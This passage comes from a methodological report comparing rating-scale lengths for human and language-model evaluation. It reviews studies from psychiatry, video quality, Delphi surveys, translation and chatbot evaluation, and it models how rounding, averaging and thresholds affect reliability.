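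Preston and Colman report that Bendig found in 1953 and 1954 that inter-rater reliability was about the same with three, five, seven and nine categories, and lower with eleven. Rounding alone would have made reliability rise gradually, from about 0.42 with three categories to about 0.49 with nine if two raters' judgements correlated at 0.50 before rounding. Either Bendig's data were too noisy to show a difference of that size, or the raters used the longer scales less consistently. The drop at eleven favours the second explanation, because rounding loses even less with eleven categories than with nine. Finn, however, found in 1972 that reliability was highest with seven.

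Psychiatrists' ratings of symptoms gave a result closer to Bendig's. Remington, Tyrer and colleagues tested 26 items from the Present State Examination, a standard psychiatric interview, in *Comparative reliability of categorical and analogue rating scales* (1979). Raters scored each symptom both on the interview's usual categories and on a continuous line. The researchers then merged the marks on the line into two, three or four categories. This did not significantly affect agreement between raters, so three categories did about as well as a continuous line. The real ratings therefore showed no sign of the steep rise in reliability up to seven categories that Cicchetti and colleagues later produced by simulation.

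Remington and colleagues concluded that reliability should not influence the number of points on a psychiatric scale. That is too strong, because a non-significant difference may still be real, and they noticed that reliability appeared to depend on the statistic they used. Their other comparison may be more useful to a team evaluating chatbot answers. Raters agreed more when they heard the same audiotape than when they interviewed the same patient separately on the same day. A stored answer is like the tape, because every rater judges the same thing.

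### Doctors and their teachers

In most studies of agreement, nobody knows the right rating. For *Does scale length matter?*, Cook and Beckman (2009) filmed doctors in training with patients and scripted some of the scenes to show unsatisfactory, satisfactory or superior work, so they knew the right rating for those scenes. Fifty-two medical teachers rated the films on a five-point and a nine-point scale.

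For overall performance, inter-rater reliability was 0.40 with five points and 0.43 with nine. This nearly matches the rounding model, which predicts 0.41 for five points and 0.42 for seven if nine points give 0.43. By the Spearman-Brown formula, only about 13% more raters would make up for using five points instead of nine.

Accuracy differed more, with nine-point ratings matching the scripted level in 54% of cases and five-point ratings in 44%. Cook and Beckman take this as evidence that nine-point scales give more accurate scores. However, nine options divide evenly into three levels of competence and five do not, so part of the advantage may come from how scores correspond to levels. Seven options don't divide evenly into three either, so a seven-point scale may not share the advantage.

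Debets, Scheepers and colleagues (2020) compared five-point and seven-point scales in *Variability of residents' ratings of faculty's teaching performance*, using ratings that doctors training in anaesthesiology in Dutch hospitals gave their teachers. They analysed 1,264 ratings from a five-point questionnaire and 2,115 from a seven-point one, using twelve statements that appeared in both. After they rescaled the five-point scores to run from 1 to 7, the average was 5.54 (standard deviation 1.06), compared with 5.61 (standard deviation 0.99) on the seven-point scale.

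The trainees used the extra options, mostly the favourable ones. For the statement that a teacher is respectful, 49% chose "totally agree" on the five-point scale and 40% on the seven-point scale. For attentive listening, "neutral" fell from 12% to 6%, probably because some trainees with a mildly good opinion could now choose "somewhat agree". The seven-point scale therefore reduced but did not remove the crowding at the top, which also affects ratings of good chatbots.

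Training programmes chose which questionnaire to use, so some of these differences may be due to the hospitals. Debets and colleagues did not compare agreement between raters. The spread of single ratings and of teachers' averages suggests that one trainee's overall score had a reliability of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on either scale. That estimate is too rough to rank the scales, because the number of raters varied by teacher.

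### Video and speech quality

Telecommunications engineers have the most experience averaging many people's ratings of one object. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets standards for the industry, recommends a five-category scale: bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. People watch a short video or hear a recording once and choose a category, and the average of their ratings is the mean opinion score. One of the agency's standards also allows nine-level, eleven-level or continuous scales for experiments that measure finer differences.

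Huynh-Thu, Garcia and colleagues (2011), in *Study of Rating Scales for Subjective Quality Assessment of High-Definition Video*, tested whether longer scales separate finer differences. Viewers rated the same video clips, damaged by compression and transmission errors, on discrete scales with five and nine levels and on continuous scales marked with five and eleven levels. Mean scores had a very strong linear relationship across the scales, and the researchers found no overall statistical differences.

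A 2010 study by Tominaga and colleagues at the Japanese telephone company NTT reached a similar result. In it, 48 people rated the same 42 videos by several methods, and the mean scores from any two methods correlated at 0.97 or higher (Pinson, *Confidence Intervals for Subjective Tests and Objective Metrics*, 2020). *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation* (2011), a review by the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, also reports the study's rating times and the viewers' opinions of the scales.

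| | Five levels | Eleven levels |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the scale that mean scores covered | 75% | 60% |
| Average confidence interval, as a share of the range covered | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Assessment time | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Ease of use, from 1 (difficult) to 5 (easy) | 4.33 | 3.25 |

Relative to the range of mean scores, the confidence intervals are slightly narrower with five levels than with eleven, but only because the mean scores were more spread out. As a share of the whole scale, the intervals are about 5% in both cases. Dividing by the range of mean scores is still the fairer comparison, since a team wants to know how large the uncertainty is compared with the differences between videos. The figures are rounded and come from one set of viewers, so they don't show that five levels are better, but they make a large advantage for eleven unlikely.

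The review advised against letting experimenters change the number of levels, on the grounds that longer scales make the task harder without improving accuracy. But it recommended seven levels, from "much worse" to "much better", for judging one video against another. This matches Krosnick and Tahk's advice on two-directional questions. Pinson reports in *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons* that after these comparisons appeared, the five-level scale became notably more popular and other methods declined.

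More recent tests are harder to interpret because they changed the task along with the scale. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) compared the five-level scale with a method in which listeners score several versions of a recording side by side from 0 to 100. Both methods ranked three clearly different speech codecs (programs that compress speech) in the same order. The codecs' scores were slightly closer together on five levels, perhaps because the scale was coarser or because listeners had no original recording for comparison. In *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (2025), people rated single videos on five points and compared pairs on seven. The five-point ratings varied less relative to the range people used, but this may reflect the difference between rating and comparing.

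### How averaging recovers the positions between categories

A panel can place a video between two categories even though no viewer can. Suppose a video's true quality is 3.4 on the five-point scale. Viewers disagree a little, so their judgements are spread around 3.4, and each viewer rounds to the nearest whole number. If the judgements have a standard deviation of 0.8, a typical panel of 24 would vote like this:

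- 3 people choose 2
- 10 people choose 3
- 9 people choose 4
- 2 people choose 5

The 24 votes add up to 82, which gives a mean of 3.42. Viewers whose judgement falls just above 3.5 vote 4 and those just below it vote 3, so the proportion of 3s and 4s shows how close the video is to the boundary.

This works only if people disagree. The next table shows how much they need to disagree, using the average vote from a very large panel for the same video.

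| Standard deviation of judgements | Share choosing 3 | Share choosing 4 | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 31% | 3.31 |
| 0.4 | 59% | 40% | 3.39 |
| 0.8 | 42% | 37% | 3.40 |

When the standard deviation is at least half a point, rounding shifts the average by less than 0.01 for videos away from the ends of the scale. Audio engineers use the same effect when they add a little noise, called dither, to a signal before rounding it.

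*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) models each vote as a random whole number whose expected value is the true quality, so the average of the votes has the same expected value. More votes also allow finer averages. On a five-point scale, a single vote has 5 possible values, the average of three votes has 13, and the average of 24 votes has 97.

The assumption about expected values can't hold near the ends of the scale unless everyone votes the same way, because nobody can vote above 5 to balance a vote of 4. With a standard deviation of 0.8, a video whose true quality is 4.8 would average about 4.59. Seven evenly spaced points over the same range would not help, since the average would be equivalent to 4.58 on the five-point scale.

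Rounding still makes each vote a little noisier. On a scale whose points are a distance d apart, it adds about d²/12 to the variance of a vote. For viewers with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the five-point scale:

1. With five points, d is 1 and the variance of a vote is 0.64 + 0.083 = 0.723.
2. With seven points over the same range, d is 0.67 and the variance is 0.64 + 0.037 = 0.677.
3. The ratio is 1.07, so a five-point panel needs about 7% more viewers to be equally precise.

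That is 26 viewers instead of 24, assuming that viewers judge equally well on both scales. With eleven points the variance would be 0.653, and five-point confidence intervals should be about 5% wider than eleven-point ones. Tominaga and colleagues did not find this difference, perhaps because their viewers used the eleven levels slightly less consistently, or just because the figures are too coarse to show it.

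The number of raters matters much more than the choice of scale. Pinson analysed 60 tests of images, video and speech, and calculated how far apart two mean scores must be for 95% of such pairs to differ significantly. For carefully run five-level tests, the gap was 0.5 points with 24 people, 0.7 with 15, 1.1 with nine and 1.5 with six. So whichever scale it uses, a team that collects three ratings per chatbot answer can't expect to tell individual answers apart unless they differ greatly in quality. Comparing two models is easier because the team can average over hundreds of answers as well as over raters.

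Averaging doesn't make every short scale adequate. In two of the tests, 16 and 19 emergency workers rated videos on the five-level scale and also said whether each was acceptable. The gap needed to tell two videos apart was 0.6 points on the five-level scale, or 15% of its length, but 40% of the yes-or-no scale. Pinson generally warns against comparing gaps across methods, but considers this difference large enough to show that the yes-or-no method was flawed. Much finer scales may also have an advantage. Fifteen experts who rated videos from 0 to 100 needed a gap of 11% of the scale, whereas 15 people using five levels need about 18%. But the experts watched different videos, and experience may have made them more consistent.

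### Scales and cut-offs

Two scales can rank objects in the same order and still lead to different decisions if the decision depends on how many raters choose a high option, as it often does in medical research. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* (Remus, Smith and Wuytack, 2021) describes a project to agree on what to measure in trials of treatments for pelvic girdle pain. The project used a Delphi survey, in which people rate the same items over several rounds and see how others rated them in the previous round. The researchers randomly assigned 205 patients, clinicians and other participants to rate importance on either a five-point or a nine-point scale.

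An item passed if at least 70% of people in three of the five participant groups, including the patients, rated it "important". That meant a rating of 4 or 5 on the five-point scale and 7, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale. In the first round, 41 of 53 items passed on the five-point scale and 29 on the nine-point scale. By the end, 24 items had passed on the five-point scale and 11 on the nine-point scale, with ten passing on both.

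The cut-offs explain at least part of the difference. If the options divide a line from 0 to 100 into equal parts, a rating of 4 out of 5 starts at 60, but 7 out of 9 starts at 67. Suppose people's judgements of an item have a standard deviation of 20. The table shows how high the average judgement must be for 70% of people to rate the item "important".

| Ratings that count as "important" | Where they start | Average needed |
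|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 out of 7 | 57 | 68 |
| 4 or 5 out of 5 | 60 | 70 |
| 7 to 9 out of 9 | 67 | 77 |
| 6 or 7 out of 7 | 71 | 82 |
| 5 out of 5 | 80 | 90 |

An item with an average of 73 would pass on the five-point scale and fail on the nine-point scale, even if no one's opinion changed. Showing people the earlier votes could widen the gap in later rounds. Remus and colleagues also suspect that a confusing label on the middle option led some people to choose an option on one side of it.

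A final meeting chose five items. All five had passed on the five-point scale, and four had passed on the nine-point scale. Remus and colleagues see this as a point in favour of the five-point scale. But more than twice as many items had passed on that scale, so its list was more likely to include whatever the meeting chose. Among participants, 64% called the five-point scale easy or very easy to use, compared with 51% for the nine-point scale. The layout caused some of that difference, since people had to scroll sideways to see all nine options.

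In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020) found that fewer treatment goals passed on a five-point scale than on a three-point or nine-point scale. They asked 87 patients awaiting a knee replacement to rate 19 goals on all three. Only the top option, "very important", counted as a pass on the five-point scale, while the top three options counted on the nine-point scale. With a threshold of 75%, 14 goals passed on the three-point scale, 6 on the five-point and 15 on the nine-point. With a threshold of 80%, one goal passed on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point.

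Patients repeated the ratings within two weeks, and which scale appeared more reliable again depended on the statistic. They gave exactly the same answer 75% of the time on the five-point scale and 68% on the nine-point scale, but quadratic weighted kappa was 0.47 on five points and 0.78 on nine. The five-point scale was unusual because its two lowest options were "I do not expect this" and "this does not apply to me", so its low kappa is weak evidence about five-point scales in general. The patients were also rating their own goals, so the repeat tested the consistency of self-reports, not agreement between raters.

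Pinson cites a video experiment in which several laboratories tested the same material. Its researchers concluded that the order of mean scores and the relative distances between them should be repeatable, but that thresholds are unreliable. A team that switches from five points to seven therefore can't keep a rule such as "release the model if 80% of answers score 4 or higher". It would need raters to score a sample of answers on both scales, then find the seven-point cut-off that passes about the same share of answers as 4 did on the five-point scale.

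## Comparisons of scales for judging text and model outputs

Computational linguists have had people judge the same texts on six-point and seven-point scales, on sliders and by direct comparison. None of the experiments below compares five points with seven while keeping everything else the same. Most changed the labels, the layout or the question as well as the number of options.

The closest substitute for a direct comparison of five-point and seven-point scales is a comparison of a seven-point scale with a continuous line. In the rounding model, going from seven points to a line improves reliability slightly more than going from five points to seven. If a line turns out to be no more reliable than seven points, then seven points are also unlikely to be much more reliable than five, unless people use lines less consistently.

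### Product reviews with known star ratings

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared six formats on 100 Amazon reviews of books, electronics, food and household goods. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged how each reviewer felt about the product. The researchers could check these judgements against the reviewer's own rating of one to five stars.

The first format had seven labelled options, including "slightly", "moderately" and "strongly" negative. The second was a slider that workers moved from a starting position. The third was a blank line on which they clicked. Each format had a one-question version and a two-question version, which asked separately how negative and how positive the review was. Ten workers judged each review in each format.

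| Format | Reliability, one rating | Reliability, average of ten | Correlation with stars, one rating (estimate) | Correlation with stars, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven options, one question | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.881 |
| Slider, one question | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.881 |
| Blank line, one question | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.877 |
| Labelled options, two questions | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.828 |
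| Slider, two questions | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.872 |
| Blank line, two questions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.879 |

The reliabilities are intraclass correlations that treat differences in raters' generosity as error. Han and colleagues reported the correlation with stars only for averages of ten ratings. The correlation for a single rating is therefore an estimate, equal to the reported figure multiplied by the square root of the ratio of single-rating reliability to ten-rating reliability.

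Seven options did as well as the slider on every measure in the table. If the slider had a reliability of 0.74, rounding alone should have lowered it to between 0.71 and 0.73 with seven options, a difference small enough to be lost in random variation. The blank line did worse than both, although, like the slider, it has no categories. How workers entered their answers, or which workers did the task, therefore made more difference than having seven options instead of a hundred.

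By the same model, a single rating on a five-point scale would have had a reliability of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.74 on the seven-point scale. With ten ratings per review, the five-point scale's correlation with the stars would have been only about 0.002 lower. Even a perfect reader of the reviews would not reach a correlation of 1, because the stars are a coarse measure and a reviewer can write warmly but still give four.

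Han and colleagues also compared single ratings with a ranking built from many small comparisons. A worker saw four reviews and chose the most positive and the most negative. Those two then reappeared with two new reviews at a time until every review was in a high, middle or low group. Two more rounds within the groups produced 27 ordered groups. Single slider ratings matched this ranking noticeably better than single ratings on the other formats did. Ties may have weakened the match for the seven options, because 100 reviews spread evenly over seven scores leave about 14 reviews with each score, but ties can't explain why the blank line also did worse than the slider.

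Han and colleagues timed workers on sets of five reviews and found that the one-question slider was the quickest format. Offering fewer options than a slider therefore didn't make the work faster. Every two-question format took longer than its one-question version.

The researchers then used the slider for a task much closer to model evaluation. Workers rated 8,000 replies to short conversations, and chatbots had written most of the replies. Three workers rated each reply in a subset of 2,000, and their ratings correlated at only about 0.3. Changing the task from judging the mood of a review to judging a reply lowered agreement far more than changing the scale length plausibly would.

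### Seven categories against a line for generated text

Belz and Kow (2011) ran an earlier test, reported in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, at a time when evaluators of computer-generated text almost always used short labelled scales. People rated weather forecasts and short descriptions of pictures, some written by computers and some by people, on either seven labelled options or an unmarked line. Belz and Kow measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the texts identically and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated. They also counted how many pairs of systems each scale distinguished.

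| Text and quality | Agreement, seven options | Agreement, line | Pairs told apart, seven options | Pairs told apart, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, adequacy | 0.60 | 0.47 | 8 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Pictures, fluency | 0.64 | 0.68 | 14 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.50 | 0.49 | 24 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Forecasts, readability | 0.53 | 0.48 | 23 of 55 | 26 of 55 |

Ratings on the line distinguished 73 pairs in total, and ratings on the seven-point scale distinguished 69. The largest difference in agreement, for the adequacy of picture descriptions, seems to be noise. When the same eight people rated the descriptions on the line a second time, their agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.60, the same as on the seven-point scale. The systems' average adequacy scores from the first round on the line also correlated more closely with the seven-point averages (0.96) than with the averages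 from the second round (0.87).

Belz and Kow also had an outside criterion, which was other participants' success at picking out the right picture from each description. This success correlated with average adequacy ratings at 0.91 on the seven-point scale, which again falls between the results from the two runs with the line, 0.87 and 0.93.

This is fairly good evidence that seven options lose little when a team averages ratings to compare systems. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options, because different people used the two scales and the layouts differed. The seven-point scale was a vertical list with a description for every option, while the line was horizontal with descriptions only at its ends. Belz and Kow recommended lines partly because their raters strongly preferred them.

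Raters who want scores between the points of a scale don't need an unlimited number of them. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) examined judgements of how relevant documents were to a search, made on a scale with about 100 levels. The scale could have limited a worker only when they had already used two neighbouring scores and wanted one in between. This could have affected fewer than 5% of the judgements, mostly at the irrelevant end of the scale.

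### When the question changes with the scale

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, reported much larger gains from continuous scores. They took 100 short texts from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and had three online workers rate each text in three ways. The first was an ordinary six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed score and a rater who thinks another sentence is twice as good gives it twice that score. In the third, RankME, workers scored the systems' sentences relative to one another.

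The researchers also varied how they asked about naturalness, informativeness and overall quality. Some workers answered all three questions about a text together, while others answered only one. These are the intraclass correlations:

| Method | Quality, asked together | Quality, asked alone | Naturalness, asked alone | Informativeness, asked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
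| Magnitude estimation | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| RankME | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

Replacing a six-point scale with a continuous one should have only a small effect. If raters had a reliability of 0.60 on a continuous scale, rounding their scores to six points would lower it to about 0.57, not to 0.41. The rest of the gain from 0.41 to 0.60 probably comes from the reference sentence, which gives all raters the same starting point, or from chance. The further rise to 0.68 with RankME can't come from extra categories, because magnitude estimation was already continuous. The obvious explanation is that raters scored several sentences against one another.

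Asking about quality on its own raised agreement on the six-point scale from 0.02 to 0.41. This may be partly because workers who answered only the naturalness question did not see the source data, so they couldn't confuse naturalness with accuracy. When workers answered all the questions together, the six-point scale had the highest agreement on informativeness, at 0.93, compared with 0.72 for RankME. A team that asks for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity at once may therefore gain more from separating the questions than from adding two points to each scale.

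### Machine translation and the 0–100 score

Evaluators of machine translation have changed their method several times. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) argued for continuous scales. The field's main annual contest, at the Conference on Machine Translation, still had people rank several translations in 2016. It later adopted direct assessment, in which a rater gives one translation a score from 0 to 100. In a newer method, Error Span Annotation, the rater marks minor and major errors in the text before scoring it on the same scale.

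Most recently, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) moved partway back towards categories. It replaced the slider with 21 options in steps of five and described five bands of quality, from "not acceptable" to "very good". In a small test, professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations by both methods, one translation at a time.

| | 0–100 slider | Steps of five, with described bands |
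|---|---|---|
| Average gap between two people's scores | 15.9 points | 13.4 points |
| Average gap between one person's two scores | 5.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Stability of the system ranking with less data | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| Errors marked per passage | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Time per passage | 151 seconds | 167 seconds |

Rounding to the nearest five moves a score by only 1.25 points on average, and it doesn't reliably bring two people's scores closer. The smaller gap between people is therefore more likely to come from the other changes: clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial, colours and the descriptions. The translators also spent 11% longer on each passage. They preferred the steps to the slider (3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.3) and the described bands to the old guidance (4.2 compared with 3.5).

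In a larger test, Zouhar and colleagues kept the new scale and varied how many translations appeared on the screen. Showing three together instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54 and the average gap between two people's scores from 20 points to 17. It also introduced a slight bias, as a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger system's translation was beside it. The contest seems to have adopted the idea, since Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, cite its forthcoming 2026 findings under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

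The raters can matter even more. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had new raters apply Error Span Annotation to English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest. The contest's raters had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and marked 0.65 errors, while the new raters spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. On the same passages, the contest's scores separated eight systems into two groups, and the new raters' scores separated them into six. The new raters also had extra examples of errors and saw all eight translations together, so skill may not account for the whole difference. But both sets of raters used a 0–100 scale, and it did not help the hurried raters tell good systems apart.

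### Why a preference is not a short scale

A rater who says which of two answers is better has only two options, or three if ties are allowed. Pairwise preference still loses less information than a rating scale with that few points, because the boundary between the options changes with the answers being compared.

Suppose two answers deserve 80 and 85 out of 100. A rater who has to call each one "good" or "bad", with the boundary at 50, will call both good, however carefully they judge. If the rater compares the two answers directly, a difference of five points can be enough to pick the better one. The rater's generosity also cancels out, because it raises both answers alike.

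Rating two answers separately often fails to record differences between them. With Max's best placement of the categories, a rater would give two randomly chosen answers the same score 23% of the time on a five-point scale and 17% of the time on a seven-point scale. Answers from two similar models would tie more often. Asking which answer the rater prefers resolves those ties, but a team still needs ratings to learn whether either answer is good and how many answers are usable.

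Belz and Kow (2010) had earlier tested comparisons in which raters also recorded how strongly they preferred one text to the other. In three pairs of experiments on generated text, raters were more consistent with themselves and with each other when they compared two texts than when they rated each one. Comparing texts also produced more significant differences between systems. These effects came from changing the type of judgement, so they do not support using seven points over five.

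In best-worst scaling, people compare more than two items at a time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used it to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. Some workers rated each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. Others saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. These two choices determine five of the six possible pairwise comparisons among the four terms.

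The researchers split the annotations in half and correlated the rankings from the two halves. With ten annotations per term in each half, the correlation was 0.95 for ratings and 0.98 for best-worst choices. If rounding were the only problem with the nine-point scale, removing it would have raised the correlation for ratings by less than 0.005. Best-worst choices had the greatest advantage for phrases such as "nothing wrong", which have a positive meaning but contain a negative word. The correlation for these phrases was 0.79 with best-worst choices and 0.17 with ratings.

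Best-worst scaling needed only three annotations per term to match the reliability of ten ratings. That is 70% fewer annotations, but each one takes more work. Han and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which best-worst choices took about 4.5 times as long as choosing a category. At that rate, three choices take as long as 13.5 ratings, so ten ratings would be faster. The ratio comes from a different task, and reading four long chatbot answers could take even longer.

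Kiritchenko and Mohammad also showed 180 terms to the same workers twice, minutes to days apart. The workers gave a different rating 37% of the time, and those ratings differed by an average of 1.27 points. A five-point scale would have hidden many of these changes without making the workers any more consistent.

Other experiments also show that rating and comparing can produce different results. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had people mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two translations side by side, or choose the better of two. The rankings from marking single translations and from choosing agreed least. Marking errors side by side agreed well with choosing, which suggests that seeing both translations changed people's judgements. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the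 Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, treat disagreement between a language model judge's direct scores and its pairwise choices as a separate reliability problem.

Comparisons also make the analysis harder when there are many systems. In *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018), workers used RankME to score five systems' outputs at once, producing 2,979 sets of quality scores. No worker saw every system on one screen, so the organizers used TrueSkill, a statistical model, to estimate an overall ranking. It placed the systems in five distinguishable groups, but some groups contained more than ten systems. Ordinary ratings only need to be averaged, provided that the same raters judge every system or the team assigns raters at random.

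Some qualities don't suit comparison. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each model-written turn in a dialogue. During the pilot study, raters struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers used a yes-or-no question instead. They kept five points for how closely a reply matched the meaning of a reference reply, but used three for style because pilot participants found five confusing. The pilot didn't measure how reliable each version was, but it shows that the sensible number of options can differ between questions about the same text.

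### Language models as raters

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.85, 0.81 and 0.84 respectively. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single student was 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. The 0 to 5 scale did best on both measures, but for answers to open-ended chatbot questions the 0 to 10 scale gave the closest match between people and models. The students and models could give fractions such as 3.7, so the experiment varied the range of numbers and not the number of categories. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and others in the study, so the ranking of the scales may not hold for current judges.

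*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) did vary the number of categories, using five more recent models and scales of 3, 5, 11 and 21 points, but not seven. On whole-number scales, changing the length moved 21.5% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale. Some of this movement comes from rounding. A text that deserves 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 is in the low third, but the nearest of three options is the middle one. If scores were spread evenly, rounding alone would move 17% of texts on a three-point scale and 8% on a five-point scale. For the sentiment of film reviews, scores on three-point scales correlated least with existing human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90, while the best formats reached 0.95. For political leaning, average agreement with existing labels fell from 0.58 on three points to 0.48 on 21, but those labels had only three categories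 and described the news outlet, not the sentence. The human labels stayed the same throughout, so these results are about how models use numbers and can't show which scale suits people.

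## How much raters of model outputs disagree

Five-point scales are common in model evaluation, but many evaluators don't use a rating scale. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. Yes-or-no judgements were the most common format, in 26% of the papers, followed by comparisons of two texts (22%), Likert items (22%) and numeric scales (21%).

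Scale lengths were the subject of an older count. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed ten years of papers on computer-generated text. Of the 85 that used rating or Likert scales, 54 used five points. Recent examples are easy to find:

- Infinity-Chat, a 2025 dataset of open-ended questions and chatbot answers, includes ratings of answer quality from 1 to 5, with 25 people rating the same answer.
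- In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers scored 900 answers about oral cancer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity.
- *Benchmark evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* used five points for each of six qualities of answers about headaches.

In 2022, OpenAI had people use a scale of 1 to 7 to rate the overall quality of answers from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

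Researchers often don't explain such choices. Only about half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read explained the choice of qualities to rate, such as coherence or relevance. Amidei and colleagues found 68 papers that treated the steps of a scale as equal, and only three justified doing so. Neither review counted how many papers justified the number of points. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on human-robot interaction, recommends five to nine options, and fewer when the task is demanding or the questionnaire is long.

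Many papers also leave out information readers need to judge reliability. Only 46% of the papers in the survey by Mei and colleagues reported how well raters agreed, and the typical number of raters was three. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that 34% of the experiments it examined from a major 2019 conference did not state how many ratings each item received.

### Consistent raters who disagree with each other

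*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026), a study of how alike different models' answers are, measured how far raters disagreed with each other and with themselves. Eight people from a university community rated the similarity of pairs of answers to the same question from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("nearly identical"). They first gave an overall rating, then a day later rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form (layout, structure and style). Three people rated each of the 90 pairs.

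Each person also saw three pairs again later in the session, with the two answers in reverse order and at least twelve other pairs in between.

| | Form | Overall | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, categories as ranks | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation between two raters | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Two raters within one point | 84% | 78% | 82% |
| Same rating when a pair was repeated | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
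| Average change when a pair was repeated | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

No rater changed a repeated rating by more than one point, but different raters were at least two points apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons. If raters had disagreed with themselves as much as with each other, about 13 of the 72 repeated ratings should have changed by two points or more.

The raters may have remembered some of their earlier answers, so the repeats probably make them look more consistent than they were. There were also only 24 repeats per question. Even so, most of the disagreement seems to come from stable differences between people. We would expect an average change of 0.21 to 0.33 if a person's judgement varied by a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

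Using seven points instead of five would reduce this disagreement only slightly. In the rounding model, it would raise the three alphas from 0.61, 0.37 and 0.33 to about 0.63, 0.39 and 0.34. For one pair of answers about graph theory, the three raters gave overall similarity scores of 3, 1 and 2. A seven-point scale would have recorded their opinions a little more exactly, but they would still have disagreed.

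The figures for form are higher partly because headings and bullet points are easy to see. Qiu and colleagues also edited some answers to vary these features, which tends to raise reliability.

Agreement "within one point" can sound better than it is, because two people choosing at random from five options would be that close 52% of the time. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, gave raters a scoring guide and a model answer for each question, and required them to justify every score from 1 to 5. Pairs of ratings were within one point 84% of the time, much as in the similarity study, but 8% were more than two points apart. Some of the large gaps came from people who gave several answers the same score after only a brief look.

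### Why some raters agree much better

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 on a six-point scale in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*. Three experts with PhD-level training rated criteria that language models had written for judging sets of search results. They rated how well each criterion would separate good sets from bad ones, and how much the ranking of the sets would change without it.

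The sixth category can't explain the difference. Going from five categories to six would raise an alpha of 0.37 only to about 0.38. Nor can written definitions explain much of it, because Qiu and colleagues defined all five of their categories and gave three worked examples. Three other differences are more plausible:

- **Material.** The criteria ranged from meaningless to decisive. The experts judged about 70% of the final set to be highly or critically useful for telling sets apart, compared with 37% and 43% of the drafts from two other models.
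- **Task.** The experts saw the correct or reference answer next to the criteria and judged a specific consequence. Someone who rates similarity in meaning has to decide which parts of an answer matter.
- **Raters.** Experts in the same field may share standards that eight people from a university community don't.

The wider range of quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If raters made errors as large as those behind an alpha of 0.37, the variance in true quality would have to be about seven times as large to produce an alpha of 0.81. On a five-point scale, nearly all the ratings would then have to be 1 or 5. The experts therefore probably disagreed less, but the study can't show whether the task or their training was responsible.

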